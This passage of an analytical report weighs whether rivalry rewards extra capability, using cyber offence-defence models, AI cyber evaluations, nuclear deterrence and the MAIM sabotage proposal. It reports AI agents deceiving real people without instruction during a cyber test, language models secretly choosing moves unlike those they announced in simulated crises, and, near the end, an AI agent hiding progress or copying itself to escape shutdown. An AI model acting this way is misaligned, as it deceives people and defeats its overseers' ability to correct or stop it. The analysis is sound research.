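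Failed transactions on a blockchain are public, however, and Capponi and Zhu used them to measure the effect of a rule change on Arbitrum. On 17 April 2025, the network began auctioning the right to a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks over the two months before and after the change, counting near-identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other. These duplicates fell by about 0.7 standard deviations on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, and the platform's revenue rose by a similar amount. A separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that duplicates fell by 36–44%, although the lower figure is only weakly significant.

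Traders on Arbitrum still compete for the same opportunities, and those without the head start now fail more often. The contest has moved from sending duplicates to bidding for priority, and bidders have to predict what the next minute of it will be worth. That probably rewards forecasting more than the old race did.

Eurex has also tightened its rules. From 20 April 2026, its limit of 30,000 messages a second on each connection covers every packet its equipment detects, including irregular ones. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that people in the industry see this as a ban on the technique Mosaic complained about. The change removes one way to gain a few nanoseconds, but Eurex still processes orders one at a time, so firms have as much reason as before to look for another.

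## Cyber attack and defence: when finding every flaw favours the defender

Firms in a trading race all want to arrive first, but the two sides in a cyber attack have different jobs. The attacker needs one flaw that still works, while the defender has to leave none, so equal capability doesn't give them even odds. If the defender fixes every flaw, it gets everything it wants, whereas evenly matched chess engines draw. A more intelligent attacker then gains nothing from its extra capability, because there is nothing left to find. This is the defensive-advantage objection to the argument from rivalry.

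### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. Some older definitions implied that it stays the same, so that if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. The ratio form makes the same assumption.

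Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They find it plausible that France would have been easier to defend if both sides had spent twice as much.

For software, they look at zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and A and D are the two sides' search efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

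S = A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, because it finds A flaws and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. With ten flaws and equal effort, one unit each gives the attacker 0.9 zero-days on average. Five units each give it 2.5, nine units give it 0.9 again, and ten give it none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds still works. When both search a lot, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

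The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which isn't always possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do this, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to cover the sky. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. In that case, more investment on both sides always helps the attacker.

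### A system with 20 flaws

The next model is this report's own. It is a simpler relative of theirs that gives a chance of success instead of a number of zero-days. A system has 20 flaws. Each side finds each flaw with probability q, independently of the other, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For any single flaw the chance of this is q(1 − q), so

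attacker's chance of success = 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^20

The last two columns of the table show what happens to that chance if only one side improves, by one percentage point.

| Each side finds | Attacker succeeds | Only the attacker improves | Only the defender improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of flaws | 62% | +6.9 points | −0.4 points |
| 50% | 99.7% | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 85% | +0.3 | −3.3 |
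| 99% | 18% | +0.2 | −18.0 |

The two sides are equally capable in every row, but the attacker gains more from further improvement in the top row and the defender gains more in the bottom one. When both find 99% of the flaws, almost all the remaining gains are the defender's. A perfect attacker would raise its chance of success only from 18.0% to 18.2%, whereas a perfect defender would cut it to zero. If the attacker finds a share a of the flaws and the defender a share d, the same small improvement is worth a/(1 − d) times as much to the defender as to the attacker. That ratio is 1/19 in the top row and 99 in the bottom one.

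The second row shows a different kind of saturation. With both sides at 50%, the attacker has five working flaws on average and needs only one, so it wins almost every time, and a small improvement by either side hardly changes the result. Equal rivals can therefore have little to gain from a small improvement even when both are far from perfect.

The defender also faces diminishing returns. Suppose each further investment halves the share of flaws the defender misses. Against an attacker that finds 99% of flaws, the chance of a successful attack falls from 18% to 9.4%, then to 4.8%. Eventually, another halving costs more than it saves.

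Unlike in the ratio form, improvements that both sides share don't cancel out here. If both always have the same tools, going from 5% to 50% helps the attacker, so the defender would be better off if neither side improved. Going from 50% to 99% helps the defender, so the attacker would then be better off if neither improved.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that near a performance ceiling, neither side can count on being better than the other, so the result depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. The ceiling need not favour the defender. In the paper's example, even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone developed with a weaker one.

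### New code, late patches and deceived people

In the model, the system never changes, the defender repairs flaws at once, and flaws are the only way in. Relaxing any of these assumptions helps the attacker, but doesn't always give the attacker a reason to become more intelligent.

Software changes constantly, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose both sides have found 99% of the 20 old flaws when an update adds five more, and each side has so far found half of those. The attacker's chance of success rises from 18% to 81%. Garfinkel and Dafoe make their long-run forecast conditional on defenders finding large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. New code also gives both sides a lasting reason to improve, because each update starts another search that the faster side may win. But the defender can search the new code first. If it finds 99% of the new flaws before releasing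 the update, the attacker's chance rises only from 18% to 22%, even if the attacker also finds 99% of them.

A patch works only once it is installed. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws but has installed only nine in ten of the patches when the attack comes, the attacker's chance of success is 90%, compared with 18% if every patch were installed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of the US health research agency ARPA-H told reporters that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, while other sectors take 60 to 90.

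Late patching helps attackers more than it supports the argument from rivalry, because it makes attacks succeed more often but also makes great intelligence less necessary for success. An attacker that finds only half the flaws would still break into that 90%-patched system about two times in three. Once a flaw is public, an attacker may not have to discover anything.

People are the hardest part to fit into the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other deception to future work, and a defender may not be able to "find and fix" every way of fooling its staff. If an attacker has a 10% chance of tricking staff into giving it access, regardless of how secure the software is, its overall chance of success is 26% when both sides find 99% of the flaws, and it never falls below 10%. It is unknown how much that 10% could rise with greater intelligence.

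AI agents have already tried deception without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Out-Law quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen unprompted deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person. AISI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents can attempt than of how often they would attempt it.

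### What AI attackers have achieved

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Compromising it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

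The network had no active defenders or defensive tools. The models started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In terms of the 20-flaw model, AISI held the defender's contribution fixed and let only the attacker improve.

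AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on fixed targets. It found that performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, with no plateau over the range measured. Each extra step therefore took a larger increase in computation than the last, as with Felten's chess ratings.

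In December 2026, AISI published the results of a harder test. Its Zero Energy network has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found one in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

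This is a real example of the model's attacker finding something that capable defenders had looked for and missed. But AISI's mistakes and choices made the job easier. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, the network lacked recent patches, and a standard Windows protection was off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

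GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on this network, so the newer model's extra capability could show up only as speed and cost. Its typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The time saved didn't change the outcome because nobody was responding to the attack. But a team that needed a day to notice and shut out an intruder would have stopped the typical GPT-6 Astra run and not the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. A defender that reacts can therefore restore some of the value of greater capability when both models already succeed every time against a passive target.

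### What AI defenders have found and repaired

The largest public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help in 54 million lines of real open-source code. The organisers had planted extra flaws in the code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected results of the final, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* breaks down the real flaws by programming language.

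| Flaws in the 2025 final | Found | Patched by the systems | Left unpatched by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in total) | 54 | 43 | 20, including 9 not found |
| Real, in Java code | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Real, in C code | 6 | 0 | 6, one of which the maintainers fixed themselves |

The count of real flaws includes only those that somebody found, since nobody knows how many others the code contains. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. The systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, a large improvement on the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

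In the 20-flaw model, an attacker who finds 86% of flaws still succeeds 99.8% of the time against a defender who patches 68%. To bring that below one half, the defender would have to patch about 96%. The 86% and 68% figures combine the work of seven teams on planted flaws, so they may not carry over to a single defender and real flaws. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, but the defender's main difficulty doesn't depend on that. An attacker who found exactly the same 54 planted flaws as the defenders would still have had 11 to use, because the defenders hadn't patched them.

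Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that more overlap favours the defender. There is little evidence on this. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, all of them found weaknesses worth patching, but AISI reports that different models had different strengths. An attacker using a different model from the defender's might therefore find some flaws the defender missed.

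Finalists kept searching for vulnerabilities after the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said that some operators think their own staff are sufficient and others can't get permission.

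Computing costs don't seem to hold either side back. Completing a repair task for about $152 and compromising a network for $168 are different achievements, more than a year apart, but both are cheap compared with the damage a serious breach can do. Premise 4, that an improvement must cost less than it wins, looks fairly safe for anyone who only uses such a model, though this doesn't extend to training a better one.

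### AI attackers against AI defenders

At least one experiment has set AI attackers against matched AI defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to break into each other's while protecting their own.

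Twelve of the matches were draws. The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, and the attacking agents got into the other machine in 28.3%. Defence had the higher success rate only when patching a flaw was enough to count as success. Only 23.9% of the defenders patched something without losing any uptime, and 15.2% did so and also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, though with 46 team results the test could easily miss a real difference.

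Captures by an attacker decided only three of the 11 decisive matches. Points for keeping services available decided the rest, so in many cases a team may have done itself more harm than its opponent did. The 20-flaw model leaves out repairs that break the system, which shouldn't count as successes.

The experiment is modest evidence for other reasons too. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software the agents ran on. The defenders had full administrative access to their own machines, while the attackers had only an address. And the defenders had to patch only one flaw, whereas the defensive-advantage objection requires patching all of them.

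*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds AI defenders to simulated networks of the kind AISI uses. The defenders strengthen the network, watch for intrusions and respond to them as they happen. They held the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario, and prevented every attack in several configurations. In several scenarios, a smaller specialised model defended as well as a frontier model, and in one complex network it detected the attacker ten times faster.

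If that holds more widely, a defender doesn't need to match its attacker's general intelligence, much as a weaker chess engine can hold a stronger one to a draw. Premise 3, that the outcome depends on relative capability, would then be false, to the defender's advantage. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also runs matches between different models, including GPT-5 and the specialised model alias1. But to test offensive-then-defensive scaling directly, researchers would need to raise the capability of attackers and defenders together through several levels, on the same networks, and see whether attackers' success rises and then falls.

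### Which side analysts expect to gain

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated flaw-finding to favour defence in the long run if the tools become good enough. They say the short-run effect is ambiguous, because more searching helps the attacker at first, but the defender benefits as both sides find more of the same flaws. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the contest's technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge".

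*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* reaches a similar view with a different argument. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but we shouldn't predict a large rise in assassinations from that alone, because the Secret Service adapts. By the same reasoning, better attack tools may raise what defenders spend without raising the number of successful attacks. Defenders would then have a reason to keep improving even though outsiders saw no change in the results.

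Eric Rescorla, however, argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when both sides find only a few flaws. They say the most sophisticated study of how often different searchers find the same flaw supports his claim, though not conclusively. Haigh warned in December 2026 that the newest models could, and "perhaps likely" can, break into some British organisations on their own. He expects models that anyone can download to reach the same level during 2027, according to Diario TI, and he advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours.

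This disagreement is partly about which defenders people have in mind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, but points out that high investment helps defence only if companies make it. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch gets little from a tool that writes one in 45 minutes. The maintainers of a major open-source project, who can check code before they release it, are much closer to the situation Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

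Defenders may also get the best models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it held the model back from general release and launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was already about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. Near parity between AI companies therefore limits how long such a head start can last, and attackers with equally good models can then exploit any flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

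The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will favour attack or defence, because tools built for defence can also speed up attack, and the balance can shift unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that both sides would have less incentive to attack if the balance shifted towards defence. The low chance of success would deter them even without a threat of retaliation.

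## Nuclear deterrence and the proposal to extend it to AI

The deterrence objection to the argument from rivalry is that a better chance of winning a war is worth little if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. Even an attack that is certain to succeed may then leave the attacker worse off than if it had never fought.

Suppose a state would gain 1,000 from winning a war but lose 5,000 to retaliation whether or not it won. With an even chance of winning, it should expect to lose 4,500 by attacking. Raising that chance to 60% cuts the expected loss to 4,400. That improvement would be worth 100 without retaliation, but here it is worth nothing because the state does better to stay at peace either way. The extra capability goes unused, like Bostrom's information that never changes a decision.

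### Secure retaliation and nuclear superiority

A state has a secure second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any first strike to devastate the attacker. Jervis (1979), in *Why nuclear superiority doesn't matter*, argued that once both sides have such a force, a military advantage no longer assures victory. He later wrote that neither superpower could win an all-out war because neither could protect itself in one. He thought the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looked more and more like a compromise, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Kennedy was unwilling to push the Russians as hard as he could if that meant using force.

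On this view, a state needs enough capability to keep its weapons safe, and more capability beyond that brings almost no benefit, whether or not the rivals are equal.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, disagreed. He started from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. Suppose each side would gain 100 by winning the crisis, and a war would cost the side with the larger arsenal 800 and the other side 1,200. The first should accept a risk of war of up to 11%, and the second only 7.7%. (These numbers are illustrative, not Kroenig's.) The side with the larger arsenal can therefore hold out longer, even though a war would be a disaster for both. The argument depends on whether leaders distinguish between two disasters of this size. Jervis, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2018), thought superiority gave little leverage to a side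 that could not protect its own civilisation.

Kroenig tested his theory on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann rejected the claim in the same journal, and Kroenig debated them on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in March 2013. In a 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons had decided past crises. Kroenig examined many of the same crises and found the opposite.

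The statistical result looks fragile. Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, second-strike forces and the stakes of each crisis, but *Survivability Not Superiority*, a re-analysis of his data, found that the effect disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which ones a researcher includes and how. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) judged both the logic and the evidence for superiority seriously flawed. Fifty-two pairings are probably too few to settle the question, and they measure the size of arsenals, which is at best loosely analogous to intelligence.

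### A hundred launchers

The security of a retaliatory force depends on the attacker's capability. Suppose, in an example constructed for this report, that an attacker must destroy all 100 of a rival's launchers in one strike, and destroys each with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is e^100. The last column of the table shows that chance if the attacker halves its miss rate.

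| Chance of destroying each launcher (e) | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | After halving the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

An attacker that improves from 0.50 to 0.90 destroys 90 launchers instead of 50, but its chance of escaping retaliation is still only about 1 in 38,000. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises that chance to more than one in three. The chance of escape therefore barely rises over a long range of capability, then rises steeply, and levels off above 0.999.

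Suppose the attacker gains G if no launcher survives and loses L if any does. Attacking is better than staying at peace only if the chance of a clean strike exceeds L / (G + L). If L is 20 times G, that chance must be above 95%, which requires e to be about 0.9995. Improving e from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the chance of a clean strike from 37% to 61%, so the attacker still has no reason to attack.

In the example, one surviving launcher counts as a complete failure. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, took the same view. Boyd (2016) quotes him as writing that leaders would recognise in advance that any decision bringing even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities was "a catastrophic blunder". But Boyd adds that when Bundy wrote this, the United States and the Soviet Union each still feared a first strike by the other.

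That fear gives the potential victim a reason to improve as well. If e has reached 0.99, adding a second hundred launchers cuts the attacker's chance of a clean strike from 37% to 13%. Better hiding places would also cut it, by lowering e. Here the attacker has to be perfect, as the defender did in the software example.

The weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. All 100 launchers may depend on the same communications, so an attacker that cut those communications might disarm the whole force without being good at hitting launchers. A shared error could just as easily save the victim, for instance if the attacker's sensors failed. Missile defence also helps the attacker. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's defences stop nine in ten of the surviving missiles, an attacker with an e of 0.90 does as well as one with an e of 0.99 and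 no defences.

### Whether technology can bring an attacker to the steep part

States have protected their nuclear arsenals mainly by hardening them, as in concrete silos, and hiding them, as on submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining both methods. According to the abstract of a talk with the same title, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. Lieber and Press conclude that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent.

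Their argument would explain some behaviour that Jervis's theory does not. If the nuclear balance made no difference, rational states would have no reason to watch it. But *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* reviews recent studies which find that states have constantly tried to offset their rivals' advantages and make their rivals' forces easier to destroy. Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, still accepts the core logic of secure retaliation but doubts that it changed politics as much as Jervis expected. A state could sensibly keep competing on the flat part of the curve if it thought that it or its rival might one day reach the steep part.

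Partial progress isn't enough, though. An attacker has to find a launcher and then destroy it. If it manages each step 95% of the time, its overall success rate, e, is only about 0.90. To reach 0.999, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018) continues the dispute over how much difference technology has made. The optimists described in NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* go further and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

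AI might speed up the search for launchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it could locate submarines in a "transparent ocean", track mobile launchers and improve missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype in such predictions and cites the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors as her example in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

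These arguments are about what AI could do, and outsiders can't check them against the most important figures, such as how often a navy loses track of an enemy submarine, because governments keep those figures secret. The launcher example suggests some caution about early successes, since a system that raised the share of launchers an attacker could find from half to nine tenths would look revolutionary but might barely reduce the victim's ability to retaliate.

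### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could break nuclear deterrence. Partly for this reason, they propose a second kind of deterrence, aimed at AI itself, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

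Hendrycks and Khoja set out why states would do this:

1. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and its rivals couldn't trust its promises not to use them.
2. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Even a rival that is only months behind could then fall hopelessly behind.
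3. A recursion might also escape its owner's control, which would threaten even the owner's allies.
4. AI projects are easy to damage. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

MAIM changes the test of whether an improvement pays. Originally the expected winnings, Δp × W, only had to exceed the cost, k. With sabotage the test becomes

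Δp × W > k + Δs × X

where Δs is how much the improvement raises the risk of sabotage and X is the value of what the saboteurs would destroy. Suppose an improvement is worth 20 and costs 5, for a net gain of 15. If it also adds five percentage points to the risk of losing a project worth 400, that adds 20 to the cost, and the improvement now loses 5.

Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to strike only at bids for dominance, which would end the rivalry. A small improvement that keeps the two sides close should add almost nothing to the risk of a strike, so near-equal rivals would keep most of their reasons to make one. If MAIM worked as intended, it would keep states at or near parity, where a small edge is worth most. It would also make some capabilities more valuable, such as spying on a rival's project and protecting one's own.

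Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening revenge for an attack, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to stop a project before it is finished, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. They also say that objections based on the standards of nuclear deterrence, such as whether the victim could identify its attacker, are irrelevant, because a project's owner has to worry about sabotage even if it couldn't trace the source.

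### Visibility, red lines and escalation

A state can only punish a rival for activity it can detect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and that they can extend its abilities considerably after training. A foreign government has to judge those abilities from a distance. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to respond.

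Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that states would spy on each other anyway, and that MAIM at least encourages them to agree on measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Their first point is fair, but it doesn't make the deterrent work. If a secret improvement carries no risk of sabotage, Δs is zero and the original incentive returns, along with an added reason to hide progress.

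Critics also doubt that anyone can say where the red line is. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the line for MAIM. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no time to react, and that a state could approach the line by letting AI take over a little more of the research each month, with no single step justifying an attack. David Abecassis thinks a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be over in days or weeks.

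Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that states could draw the line earlier if a recursion proves too late. That moves them towards MIRI's proposal to draw the line at things that are easier to watch, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which would delay some of AI's benefits.

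The hardest objection to answer seems to be about incentives. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argue that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, since both lose the project. If so, the state might as well carry on and hope to succeed. Suppose success would be worth 1,000, finishing the project would cost another 50, and saboteurs would stop it nine times out of ten. Carrying on would still be worth 50 on average, compared with nothing for stopping.

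Sabotage may not be very reliable. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and that developers can restore a version of a model saved before the damage. In the exercises MIRI's analyst has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but stopped neither. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly favourable to deterrence, also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without permanently halting it.

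To stop a determined state, its rivals would have to escalate by threatening more than the project. MIRI calls this a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. The punishment could mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

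Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to divert resources from research to protecting its project. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and its rivals would learn what it intended. They think states are less likely to miscalculate if the steps of escalation are announced in advance than if they act without a plan. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow AI development, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat would stop states from trying.

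### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

All of this assumes that the party facing the threat weighs it much as a government would. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave in the role of national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with six games for each pair of different models and one for each model against itself.

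Each model led a fictional nuclear power based loosely on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Whoever gained enough territory won. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and told only the player who had made the choice.

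At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic attack (attacks on major cities). All-out strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that were actual nuclear strikes or something more severe. Nuclear superiority didn't help much either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force but never won, because its opponents had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive as the deadline approached, and it won 75% of them with the same forces.

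Games between equally capable models had no typical result. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished in seven, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using any. The scenarios were different, so the models' dispositions may explain only part of the contrast. Better forecasting may have helped, since the three models' overall win rates rose with the accuracy of their forecasts. Claude was the most accurate and won 67% of its games, but it won only a third of those with deadlines and lost its lead there.

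Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. The rules are a more serious problem for drawing conclusions about deterrence. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding meant losing territory. Threats of strategic attack counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation".

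Most importantly, the game barely penalized players for nuclear war. Their forces wore down, but as Payne describes the scoring, a player lost no points when its own cities were destroyed and could win after a strategic attack unless both sides launched one on the same turn. The scoring therefore hardly reflected secure retaliation, which was why Jervis thought superiority useless. A model's escalation may have been a reasonable response to these rules. Payne also had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), extends this kind of research to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

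### What would deter an AI agent

Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so easily because they lack human fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid in 1962, and the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on images of Hiroshima. He also suggests that the taboo may be weaker among people than it seems, because perhaps no crisis since 1945 has tested it hard enough to reveal this.

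Jervis's argument requires the attacker to value something that the victim can still destroy, and to take that into account, but it doesn't strictly require the attacker to feel fear. An AI agent with aims of its own would usually meet this condition, because it could hardly pursue them after losing its hardware. But unlike a state, it might lose very little if it doesn't care about cities or keeps copies of itself in places its rival can't reach.

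In the launcher example, a state that considers retaliation 20 times as bad as victory is good won't attack until e is about 0.9995. An agent that considers retaliation only a quarter as bad as victory is good has a threshold of 0.984. Even this agent would gain nothing by raising e from 0.50 to 0.90. The flat part of the curve comes mostly from the need to destroy every launcher, and much less from how bad the attacker considers retaliation. But an agent to which the loss meant practically nothing might attack at any level of capability, and deterrence would fail completely.

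MAIM depends on governments in a way the launcher example does not. Governments have spies, armed forces and diplomats who can agree on red lines, and they threaten projects that belong to another government or to companies under its authority. An AI agent deciding whether to improve itself would face the same kind of calculation if people or other agents could shut it down for getting too far ahead. It would then have reason to stay within the limit or hide its progress. If it could copy itself beyond the saboteurs' reach, X in the formula would be small, and the threat would do little to discourage it.

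## AI agents that bargain, trade and collude

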